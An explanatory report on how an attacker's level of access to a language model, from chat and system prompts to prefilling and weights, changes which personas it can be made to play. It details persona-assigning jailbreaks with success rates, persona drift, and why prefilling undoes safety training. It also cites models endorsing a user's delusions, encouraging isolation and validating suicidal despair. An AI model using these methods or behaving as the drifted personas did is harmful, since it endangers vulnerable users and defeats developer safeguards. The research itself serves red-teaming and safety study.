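# How an attacker's access to a language model changes which characters it can be made to play

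## What is a language model character, and what does it mean to reach one?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies make chat assistants by training such a program further until it answers as one particular character, which is helpful, polite, and unwilling to assist with certain requests. The same program can still produce the words of other characters, such as a pirate or a machine that wishes people harm. The characters an outsider can bring out depend on the model and on the outsider's access to it. A person at a chat window can only type messages. Developers who pay for programmatic access can often write standing instructions too, and anyone who has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can alter the model itself. A model that never behaves a certain way in a chat window may therefore still be made to do so by someone who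 has its weights.

### Text prediction and the chat format

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of some tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, and T is a setting that engineers call the temperature, then

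P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the top-scoring token; a high one spreads it out. An exponential never reaches zero, so every token keeps some chance of appearing at every step, however small.

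Chat works the same way. Software joins the conversation into one text using a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show who contributed what. Most templates have three roles. The system prompt holds instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation, the user turns hold what the person types, and the assistant turns hold the model's replies. To get a reply, the software opens an assistant turn and lets the model continue from there. Google's Gemma-3-27B has no system role, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) put the instruction to play a character in the user's message.

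Developers train these models in two stages. During pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, web pages and code. This produces a base model, which continues any text in whatever way seems likely. During post-training, they use conversations in the chat format to show the model good replies, or reward it for replies that people rate highly, and the assistant turns come to sound the way the company wants.

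### The persona selection model

Predicting the next line of a novel or the next post in a forum argument requires some model of who is talking and what that person wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, starts from this observation. It argues that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and the robots of science fiction, and that post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits. The paper credits earlier writers with the idea and aims to name it and collect the evidence.

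On their account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. Training on a prompt x and a reply y should move the Assistant towards the sort of character that would say y in answer to x. This explains a finding that surprised many researchers: training a model to slip security holes into code without being asked also makes it express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who secretly adds security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training strengthens the malicious character as a whole. The broad change does not appear if the prompts in the training data openly ask for insecure code, since writing bad code on request is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

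Most of these results were already public when Marks, Lindsey and Olah wrote, so they support the theory less strongly than successful predictions would. Later experiments test it more directly. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers took early snapshots of a model during pre-training and extracted directions in its internal states that correspond to character traits. Those directions still shifted the same traits in the finished chat model, as one would expect if post-training draws on characters learned in pre-training instead of building them.

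Two other studies suggest that post-training does more than select among the characters a model learned in pre-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to put the desired values into a model from the first token of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). A clear difference emerged only after post-training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that post-training changed the influence of personas on a model's answers unevenly. The average strength of that influence after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times that of the base model, depending on the pair of models. In OLMo-3, one stage of post-training strengthened the influence for 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, but contrasts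 based on gender shrank in all three tasks. So one can't predict which characters a chat model will show by assuming that post-training weakens all of the base model's characters equally.

The Assistant this process produces is also less uniform than its name implies. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an online essay about the theory, describes it as a distribution over possible Assistant personas, with the conversation history and the system prompt affecting which one appears. Outsiders write both, so they can influence which persona the model plays.

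Marks and colleagues say they do not know how much of a model's behaviour their theory covers, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the underlying program has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other is the "operating system" view, in which the program only runs the simulation and every aim belongs to some character in it. In between is a "router" view, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism that selects which character appears when.

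Marks and colleagues report evidence on both sides. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook's metadata, much as a base model would. That is evidence against a program with steady aims of its own. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a task the model prefers and tails meant a harmful one. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, the base model stayed near even odds, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues think such results do little to settle the matter. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, adds that companies expanded post-training a good deal in 2025, and that models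 that go through more of it may become less like characters.

This doubt matters in practice because a safety tester who works from a list of characters will miss any behaviour that doesn't belong to a character, however long the list is.

### How researchers score a character

A character is a consistent set of traits, values and manner, so a single harmful answer does not amount to one. A tester has to look for the character across many questions that do not call for it.

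Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this to map 275 roles. For each role, they asked the model the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a bitter character and a diplomatic one would answer differently. A second language model sorted each answer into one of three classes: fully in the role, with no mention of being an AI; partly in the role, with some of its traits but still describing itself as an AI; or not in the role. Lu and colleagues kept a role for their analysis if at least ten answers fell into one of the first two classes.

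Ten answers out of 1,200 is less than 1%. That threshold was sensible for its purpose, which was to gather enough material to measure the model's internal states in each role, but it is too low to support the claim that a system prompt turns the model into a zealot. Anyone who uses this kind of scoring to judge safety has to choose a threshold and justify it.

Preferences also distinguish characters. The first stage of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fitted a preference value for each of 500 tasks under the default Assistant and each of fifteen other personas. Each character then becomes a list of 500 numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how much the characters differ. This method doesn't need a judge to decide how a character such as a pirate should sound. It would presumably miss differences in manner between characters who like the same tasks.

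Both methods work best on traits that appear across many topics. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that both would miss, in which developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a liar, or it might learn to switch, on that one topic, from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it switches, a few hundred questions on other topics would elicit only the well-informed character.

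### A definition of reachability

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft, has long used the idea of a reachable set, which is every state that some permitted input can bring a system to. Two 2023 papers applied the idea to language models.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, define the reachable set as the complete sentences that a model can generate from a given starting token. They see at once that this is too generous. Every token always has some probability, so at a high enough temperature the set holds every possible string, nearly all of it gibberish. They therefore add a threshold θ and keep only the sentences x that the model produces with probability at least θ:

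R_θ = { x in R : P(x) ≥ θ }.

A model is controllable, in their sense, if every meaningful sentence has a starting point that leads to it almost certainly (θ close to 1) within a limited number of steps. They suggest the limit might be "a work day of the prompt engineer". They ultimately aim to reach a meaning, which they define as a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. Reaching a meaning is similar to reaching a character, because a judge that accepts many different answers as the same zealot acts as such a classifier.

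Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, and that a skilled adversary could therefore steer it anywhere. Their proof depends on a postulate about how models map prompts to meanings, which they call the most fragile element of the analysis and say cannot currently be tested. Their experiments examine whether a language model can judge the quality of sentences, and do not measure any reachable set.

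*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) measures a reachable set for a much simpler target than a character, a single token. Given a piece of text and a target token, it tests whether placing some string of at most k extra tokens before the text makes the target the model's top choice to come next. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of such cases if the share of targets outside the reachable set is at most ε. The paper excludes the trivial case in which the controller writes the target itself. The same exclusion has to apply to characters once an attacker can write part of the reply, so the judge should score only the words that the model produced.

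For characters, the definition needs five ingredients. Let C be a list of characters and A an access level, meaning the full list of things that an interface lets someone do. An action a is anything that A permits, from one message to a long conversation or a thousand repeated tries, and cost(a) is what it takes in queries or computation. S_c(a) is the judge's score for character c on the model's answers after action a, and τ is the score that counts as being in character. Then the reachable set is

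The set of reachable characters, R(A, B, p), contains every character c in C for which some action a permitted by A, with cost(a) ≤ B, has Pr[S_c(a) ≥ τ] ≥ p.

A character is reachable at an access level if some action permitted at that level and within budget B makes the judge's score pass the threshold with probability at least p. The probability is over the random sampling of tokens.

Whether a character is reachable can depend on p and B, even when the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose a certain system prompt makes the model play a malicious character in one conversation out of a hundred, and the character then lasts through all of the judge's questions. If the attacker is allowed one conversation and p is one half, the character is unreachable. It becomes reachable if p is lowered to 1%. It also becomes reachable if p stays at one half but the attacker can open a hundred separate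 conversations, because the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A 95% chance would take about 300 conversations.

Repeated attempts help less with reaching a character than with getting a single answer, though. If each answer to a prompt independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, an attacker who wants one harmful answer and can try ten times succeeds with probability 89%. A judge who asks 240 questions and requires half of the answers to be in character will see about 48 such answers on each attempt, and almost never 120. Retrying the same prompt therefore doesn't help, and the attacker has to find a better action. This is one reason attack success rates, which count single answers, can't be used to measure the reachability of a character.

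Experiments by Bhargava and colleagues show that the success rate also depends heavily on the list of targets. When the target was the token that actually came next in a Wikipedia text, a prefix of ten tokens or fewer made the model produce it more than 97% of the time in all the models they tried. For the 75 tokens that the model already rated most likely, the figure was at least 85%. For targets spread evenly from the most likely token in the vocabulary to the least likely, it fell to 46% in Falcon-7b, a small open model. Calling a model "97% controllable" is therefore nearly useless without the list of targets. The same applies to characters, since a list of cheerful professionals will give a different percentage from a list of villains.

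### What an attacker can do

An affordance is a single power that an interface grants, and an access level is a bundle of affordances. Bhargava and colleagues sort the ways to control a model into changing its input, changing its weights, and processing the text after it is generated. For attackers, reading also matters, which means learning something about the model without altering what it does.

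| Affordance | What it lets someone do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Write the user's turns | Writes to the input |
| System prompt | Write the instructions that precede the conversation | Writes to the input |
| Conversation history | Supply earlier turns, including replies that the model never gave | Writes to the input |
| Replies | See the text that the model generates | Reads from the model |
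| Logprobs | See the logarithms of the probabilities of candidate next tokens | Reads from the model |
| Prefill | Write the start of a reply, which the model then continues | Writes to the output |
| Logit bias | Raise or lower the score of chosen tokens before the draw | Writes to the output |
| Temperature | Make unlikely tokens appear more or less often | Writes to the output |
| Text completion | Have the model continue raw text with no roles marked | Writes to the input and the output |
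| Internal states and gradients | Inspect the model's computation, and how each input token affects it | Reads from the model |
| Activation steering | Add a fixed vector to the internal states while the model runs | Changes the internals |
| Further training | Adjust the weights on examples of one's own choice | Changes the internals |

Some of these labels are conventions. The model processes a prefill as text to continue, just as it does a user's message. This report classes prefilling as writing to the output because the prefill sits in the assistant's turn, which post-training has taught the model to treat as its own words. In text completion there is no clear line between input and output, because the caller decides where the input ends and the reply begins.

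A user of a consumer chat app can usually write the user messages and read the replies, and do little else. Whoever holds the weights has every kind of access in the table, because they run the software and can add any control it lacks. Paid API access falls in between, and companies differ in what they include.

### The true set and the set that testers find

Adding an affordance can never shrink the true reachable set. Suppose access level A′ includes everything in A plus a new affordance. The attacker can leave the new affordance unused, so A′ permits every action that A permits, and each action uses the same amount of the budget and has the same effect on the model. Any action that puts a character in R(A, B, p) therefore also puts it in R(A′, B, p). Likewise, a larger budget or a lower p can never shrink the set.

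The argument depends on both interfaces leading to the same model and on the second allowing everything the first does. These conditions often fail in practice. A company may offer logprobs only on an older model, or publish the weights of a small model and sell chat access to a large one. The interfaces then differ in model as well as access, so neither reachable set has to contain the other.

An affordance that only lets an attacker read information, such as logprobs, may not change the true set of reachable characters. Seeing logprobs does not change what the model would say. A character counts as reachable if a suitable action exists, and the right prompt exists whether or not anyone can see the probabilities. But a real attacker has to find that prompt, which usually takes far more work than the final query, and read access can make the search much easier.

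The true set differs from the found set, which is the characters that a given team manages to bring out with a given method and budget. If the judge makes no mistakes, everything in the found set belongs to the true set, so the found set is a lower bound. The found set does not necessarily grow with access. Suppose one team spends a thousand queries on system prompts and finds eight characters. A second team, which can also write the start of the reply, splits a thousand queries between the two methods and finds six. The second team found fewer because it searched each method less thoroughly, not because the extra access made the model safer. To correct for this, whatever works at a lower access level should be included in the results for every higher level that contains it. Published comparisons that skip this step can show a stronger attacker doing worse.

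Bhargava and colleagues found their prefixes of four or more tokens with an algorithm that reads the model's gradients. This requires access to the weights, although anyone who can write to the input could then use the prefixes. Reading the gradients increased the number of targets known to be reachable without changing which targets could be reached. When the search failed for more than half of the evenly spread targets, they described those tokens as unreachable, but they noted elsewhere that such experiments can only give a lower bound on what is reachable. The lower bound is the correct description, because a better search, or the same search with longer prefixes, might have reached many of the rest.

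Showing that an output lies outside the true reachable set requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model that lets tokens exchange information. If the layer's response to the fixed text alone is further from the desired output than a limit computed from the weights, no prefix of k tokens can produce that output. The limit rises in proportion to k, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs for longer prefixes. A complete model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to complete models.

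## Which characters can an attacker reach through chat and the system prompt?

The most direct approach in a chat window is to ask the model to be someone else. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which the first user message told Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to play an information broker who arranges insider trading. The model accepted the role and gave unethical advice in response to several follow-up questions.

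The model did not stay in the broker character. When the user asked the broker about his background, the model's internal states moved further from those of the Assistant persona. When the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader might research a portfolio, they moved back. After enough explanations, the model refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the samples, though it had consistently complied before. This is a single conversation, but it shows a difficulty for an attacker who wants practical instructions from a character. The attacker has to ask how-to questions, and in this case those questions moved the model back toward the Assistant.

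### Persona drift in long conversations

Lu and colleagues track these movements with a measure they call the Assistant Axis. While a model writes, its layers compute a long list of numbers for every token. Averaging the lists over many replies gives one vector for the default Assistant and one for each other role the model has played. The axis v is the Assistant's vector minus the mean vector of the roles that the model played fully:

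v = m(Assistant) − m(roles).

The component of a reply's average vector along v then measures how Assistant-like the model's state was while it wrote that reply. An attacker can change this component through chat alone, although computing it requires the weights.

To find out which conversations do so, Lu and colleagues had one language model play the user and another the assistant. The assistants were the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no system prompt. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns as the user, so that the results would not depend on one model's habits. Each pairing produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas (coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI), for a total of 3,600 conversations.

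Coding kept all three models close to the Assistant throughout. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three away from it, whichever model played the user. Writing help fell in between, with little movement in Qwen and Llama but some in Gemma, probably when the user asked for a particular creative voice. Llama drifted furthest in philosophical conversations. Lu and colleagues plot the drift in units of each model's internal states. These units have no common scale across models and can't be converted into a share of out-of-character replies.

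Lu and colleagues conclude that certain topics cause drift "without intentional jailbreaking" (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety training). Their instructions to the simulated users weaken this conclusion a little, because they asked the user model to behave like a natural person seeking help but also to evoke interesting persona behaviour in the model it was talking to. Real users would presumably do less to provoke such behaviour. Lu and colleagues call for the study to be repeated with human participants.

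Lu and colleagues also studied which messages come just before drift. They turned about 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message, and much less on its position a turn earlier. Messages lowered the position when they demanded that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its inner experience, asked for writing in a specific voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Bounded tasks and technical questions raised it.

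If drift depends mostly on the latest message instead of accumulating turn by turn, an attacker might do about as well with a short conversation that ends on the right message as with a long one. But Lu and colleagues note that each message depends on the conversation before it, and they did not test short conversations against long ones.

### Does drift lead to harm?

Several of the drifted conversations ended badly. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. Qwen hedged at first, then endorsed the theory, and kept endorsing it after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In others, Qwen encouraged a traumatised user to rely on it alone, and Llama endorsed the despair of a user who was hinting at suicide. Lu and colleagues picked these conversations as illustrations, so they show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

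A separate experiment measured how often the models gave harmful answers. It combined 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each one with 440 different harmful requests. The correlation between a model's position on the axis in the opening exchange and the share of harmful requests it then satisfied was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that share. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the share depended on the role. An angel and a demon sit at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gave many more harmful answers.

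Leaving the Assistant persona therefore makes harm possible, but not always likely. A tester who flags every departure from the Assistant would also flag the angel. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic suggests that drift in natural conversation may be more worrying than deliberate attack, since it can affect people who weren't looking for another character. Drift is an imprecise tool for an attacker, because the user's message determines how far the model moves but gives less control over which character appears.

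### Demonstrations and repeated tries

A user can evoke a character without naming it by showing the model how that character answers. This relies on in-context learning, the tendency of language models to continue patterns in the text before them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used this method to evoke ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic people from past eras. They left the system prompt empty and put up to 32 question-and-answer pairs before the test questions. The answers gave biographical facts in the first person without naming the person. Llama 3.3 70B adopted the characters more often as the number of pairs grew.

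They also compared the pairs with a system prompt that described the same character outright. They measured the effect with a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states and scores how true the model represents a statement to be. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the person would have rejected. If a model has taken on the character, the probe should score the two groups differently. The gap between the groups was 0.86 on the probe's scale with the system prompt and 0.46 with 32 pairs. Neutral facts of the same length and facts borrowed from other characters produced no such effect, so the effect came from the content of the pairs.

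Demonstrations thus had the same kind of effect as a description, at about half the strength. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the system prompt's position, because the system prompt also describes the character's era, manner and limits of knowledge at length, while the demonstrations only hint at him. It is also unclear whether 32 examples would bring out a malicious character, because post-training works directly against malice but probably not against harmless characters like Darwin.

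An attacker using a chat app can paste such pairs into a message, but can't place the answers in the assistant's turns. They could do that through an interface that accepts conversation history.

Trying again takes a chat user almost no effort, but it helps mainly with getting single answers. In the insider-trading conversation, the model refused the passport request in half of the samples. If the attempts are independent, a user who regenerates that reply five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer, but the model is hardly any more likely to keep playing the broker.

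### Who writes the system prompt, and why models give it more weight

In most chat interfaces, the application's developer controls the system prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, describes giving the model a persona as a core use of them. A bank might make its assistant a formal adviser that discusses only banking, and a game company might make its assistant a wizard. Users don't normally see the system prompt.

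The builder needs such instructions to hold when a customer asks for something else. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes how this works. The system message is marked as the highest-privilege role, and training teaches the model to obey it throughout the conversation, even when a later user message conflicts with it. Some providers add a developer role that ranks between system and user.

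Because of this design, an attacker who moves from a chat app to an interface that lets users write the system prompt (only some products do) can put persona text in the position the model is trained to favour. The move also removes the application's own instructions, which might have told the model to stay polite and on topic. The drift experiments above ran with no system prompt, so they resemble a bare programming interface more than a finished product.

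The attacker can also word the same request in many ways. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines the set of all system prompts that describe a persona and ask for it, and a score for how strongly the model shows the persona under any one of them. An attacker needs only the prompt that works best, so an ordinary test that averages the score over a few system prompts per character may understate what an attacker can reach.

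### The persona map

Lu and colleagues used system prompts to map 275 roles, based on 330,000 answers from each of the three models. A judge sorted the answers into three classes. The lowest, no role-play, includes both outright refusals and answers in which the model said it could not be the role but offered help with related tasks.

A role produced one vector if at least ten answers played it fully, and another if at least ten played it partly, with the model still calling itself an AI. Every role could thus contribute two vectors, for a maximum of 550. The totals that Lu and colleagues report are lower, and they put limits on how many roles each model took on:

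| Model | Vectors, out of 550 | Roles with at least ten answers in both classes | Roles with fewer than ten answers in either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 188 or more | 43 or fewer |
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 173 or more | 51 or fewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 102 or more | 86 or fewer |

Qwen has 463 vectors for 275 roles, which is 87 fewer than the maximum of two per role. A role that the model never took on accounts for two missing vectors, so there can be at most 43 such roles. At least 188 roles must have produced both vectors, because there are 188 more vectors than roles. So for at least two thirds of the roles, Qwen sometimes played the part fully and sometimes played it while still calling itself an AI.

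The published analysis names many of the roles that passed, although the counts don't show which ones a model turned down. Qwen produced vectors for hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler, Llama for ghost, virus and void, and both Gemma and Llama for zealot and narcissist. Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 240 character traits instead of roles, including bitter, callous and arrogant. They used paired system prompts that asked for each trait or its opposite, and kept a trait if the judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, differed by at least 50 in at least ten pairs. All 240 traits qualified in Qwen and Llama, and 239 in Gemma.

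Models played professional roles differently from fantastical ones. Lu and colleagues selected the 50 roles nearest the Assistant end of the axis, including researcher, debugger and lawyer, because unmodified models typically adopted them while keeping their identity as an AI. Qwen, told to be a debugger and asked its name, replied that it was Qwen, made by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Gemma, as a psychologist, invented the name Dr. Lex but explained that it was an AI. Llama took on a human identity most readily. As a planner, it gave itself a man's name and a career in strategy, though it tended to admit to role-playing when asked directly. This may explain why Llama has the fewest vectors. If it usually plays a role fully, few of its answers fall in the partial class.

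The map's low threshold is one weakness in using it to estimate what a system prompt can reach. Another is that the judge graded each answer separately, so the map doesn't show whether a role held up through a conversation. It does show that the reach is broad. With five short prompts written by another language model, and no search for better ones, all three models left the plain Assistant at least occasionally for most of the roles on a list that runs from accountants to demons.

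### Jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona

Attackers use the same method to get harmful answers. Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 test cases from an earlier collection covering 44 categories of harm. Each case pairs a system prompt that assigns a persona likely to comply, such as an extremist or a con artist, with a question for that persona. The unmodified models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. A language model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

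The jump to 65% or more happens partly because the persona makes the model willing to give harmful answers, and partly because it supplies the harmful subject. Some of the questions are harmless by themselves. One asks which strategies work best for reducing overhead costs, and it becomes harmful only because the system prompt has the model play a tax evader. Without a persona, a model that answers with ordinary business advice hasn't refused anything. So the low baseline partly reflects harmless questions, and the jump doesn't measure only how far the persona weakens refusals.

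The average also doesn't show how much retrying would help. The lowest rate, 65.3%, could mean that about two thirds of the cases work every time and the rest never do, in which case a second attempt would gain nothing. It could also mean that every case works about two thirds of the time, in which case at least one of two independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.347², or 88%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and finding out would require many samples of each case.

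These figures all count single harmful answers, so they are weak evidence that the character persists. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was a frontier model or was trained in step-by-step reasoning, and that they switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. The rates may be quite different on current commercial models.

### How firmly a system-prompt character holds

A character in the system prompt can be easy to establish and still easy to dislodge. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open Character Training* with eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones. For each persona, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements about the character. They then used it to give three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) the character in different ways, including activation steering and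 a system prompt that listed the traits and told the model to embody them.

The last method was to train the character into the weights in two steps. First, a larger model answered thousands of prompts in character, and the small model was trained to prefer those answers to its own. Then the small model generated 12,000 texts in its new character, some of them reflections on itself and the rest conversations with a copy of itself, and was trained on those as well. The training data left out the system prompt so that the model would learn the character as its normal behaviour.

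To test how well each character held, Maiya and colleagues gave the model 500 ordinary prompts with an added instruction to drop the act. They used eight such instructions, which asked in various wordings for neutral or natural answers. A classifier then predicted from the answer alone which of the eleven personas the model was supposed to have. If the model had gone back to sounding like a standard assistant, the answer would contain few clues to its persona, and the classifier would often be wrong.

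The system-prompt characters broke most easily, and the models often went back to generic helpful answers. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained characters were the most robust on average. A language model judging coherence also chose the trained character's answer over the prompted one's 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which is barely distinguishable from chance. All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the gap between trained and prompted characters might be smaller in large models, which follow detailed instructions better.

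A second test in the same paper covers only trained characters. The original model answered a first message in its usual Assistant voice, and the researchers then asked the trained model to continue the conversation. They scored the second reply with F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. With both training steps, the models scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. With only the first step, they scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, because they more often slipped into the voice of the earlier reply. An attacker who can write the conversation history could insert a similar reply and make some trained characters slip in the same way.

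For large models, the closest evidence comes from Sturgeon and colleagues. A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the assigned historical figure in 100% of answers to questions about its name, birthplace and occupation. On open-ended questions about its view of the world, a judge gave the same characters an average score of only 59, on a scale from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). Fine-tuning on 300 in-character examples, with the system prompt still in place, raised the average to 87. A model's answers about its identity therefore overstate how thoroughly it has taken on a character.

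The trained characters also varied in depth. The researchers wrote one of the character's false beliefs into the model's reply and then challenged it. Models fine-tuned on 300 examples stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 62% for models trained with the method of Maiya and colleagues.

Other studies have also found that prompted characters are fragile. *Prompt Governance?* collects studies in which persona prompts were brittle, had little influence on the content of answers, or had seemingly random effects. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kenneth Li and others in which characters set by system prompt faded within a few turns, as the model's attention to the system prompt weakened.

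How much this fragility hinders an attacker depends on who is talking to the model. Maiya's instructions to break character all came from a user who wanted the character gone. An attacker who controls the system prompt usually writes the user's messages too, and has no reason to send such an instruction. The risk for that attacker is that the character fades, which they can counter by repeating the instruction to play it. Fragility matters more when the attacker builds an application for other people, because a suspicious customer might ask the model to stop pretending.

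The experiment also did not test whether a well-trained Assistant resists a hostile system prompt, which is the case that matters most to a developer. The study offers only indirect evidence on this. In another part of it, a system prompt told the model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which it had chosen. Before character training, the three models' preferences among about 150 traits correlated at 0.44 on average. After all three had trained on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87, and the preferences were stronger. So training can strongly affect which character a model takes on when the system prompt leaves the choice open. It remains unclear how much training helps when the system prompt is explicit.

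### The same text in the user turn and the system turn

One could test what the system prompt adds by putting the same persona text in the user's message and in the system prompt and comparing the resulting characters. Researchers have made this comparison with rules, such as formatting requirements that a program can check.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) moved checkable instructions from the system message to the start of the user message without changing anything else. Most of the leading models of early 2025 followed the instructions less well when they were in the system message. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, scoring almost the same in both positions. The paper concludes that learning to follow users doesn't by itself teach models to follow system messages precisely, and that they may need explicit training for it. Such training helped in the paper's experiments.

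*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that moving rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance in some newer models and lowered it in others. It gave five models an essay task with a block of rules, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message with the system prompt empty. With 160 rules, the move raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku and 5.1 points in Qwen 35B, lowered it by 1.8 points in Qwen 27B and 8.7 points in Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. In Gemini Flash, it also reduced the number of rules at which compliance began to break down from about 82 to about 46.

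Both studies gave the models instructions that nothing contradicted. The priority of the system prompt should matter most when there is a conflict, and an attacker who wants a malicious character is asking for something that conflicts with post-training. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests conflicting instructions. It compares a constraint in the system prompt alone, a constraint in the user's message alone, and opposing constraints in both. Another condition puts both opposing constraints in one user message, which shows whether the model is responding to the roles or only to the order of the sentences. The paper also phrases each side's constraint in five styles. However, the constraints it tests are still rules rather than characters.

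No comparable experiment with persona text on recent models seems to exist, so the gain from using the system prompt is unknown. Subtracting the figures in this section wouldn't give an estimate, because the jailbreak rates of 65.3% to 88.5% come from persona text in the system prompt, while the evidence for persona text in the user's message is a conversation about insider trading. Demonstrations and descriptions also differed in both wording and placement.

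Putting a persona in the system prompt may give an attacker some gain in some models, because providers train models to adopt personas placed there and because it leaves the user's turns free for ordinary questions. But the gain may be small. The rule experiments show that a privileged position doesn't reliably produce better compliance, and the drift experiments show that the latest user message strongly affects the model's state. Some of the gain might also come from removing the application's own instructions, which an attacker could achieve on any interface that leaves the system prompt empty. Separating these effects would take at least three conditions: persona text in the user's message beneath a typical product's system prompt, the same text in the user's message with no system prompt, and the same text in the system prompt itself. Each condition could be tested with the 240 questions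 and graded scale that Lu and colleagues used, provided that each answer came from within a continuing conversation.

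## What does writing the start of the model's reply add?

An attacker who controls the system prompt can describe a character, but the model still writes every word of the reply. With prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words, or the first few hundred, and the model continues as if it had written them. Anyone who runs a model's weights can do this. Some commercial interfaces have also offered prefilling, though companies have since removed it from some.

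Published tests of prefilling measure harmful answers, revealed secrets or stated preferences. They show that a prefill strongly affects what a model writes next. It is much less clear whether a prefill also produces a character that lasts.

### Splitting a reply into its opening and the rest

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the reply is cut at any point, the product splits into two factors:

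P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest given opening).

Both factors also depend on the prompt, which stays the same. A prefill sets the first factor to 1, because the attacker supplies the opening, and does not change the second.

Suppose that, before safety training, a model answers some harmful request with a cooperative opening one time in ten, and then gives the harmful content 80% of the time, so a user who asks gets the harmful answer this way 8% of the time. Safety training then cuts the probability of the opening to one in a million but leaves the 80% unchanged. If every other opening leads to a refusal, a chat user now succeeds with probability 0.0000008. On average, that user needs 1.25 million tries, while a user who can prefill the opening needs 1.25. For a 95% chance of success, the chat user needs about 3.7 million tries and the user who can prefill needs two.

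The chat user needs 1/P(opening) times as many tries as the prefilling user, here a million times as many, whatever the value of the second factor. If training had also cut the second factor from 0.8 to 0.001, the prefilling user would need about a thousand tries and the chat user about a billion. A developer who wants protection against prefilling therefore has to lower the second factor, because making the opening even rarer doesn't affect a user who can write it themselves.

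Every reply is possible in principle without prefilling, but prefilling makes some of them practical to obtain. An attacker limited to a thousand queries is very unlikely to get the harmful answer in the example through chat, but can easily get it with a prefill.

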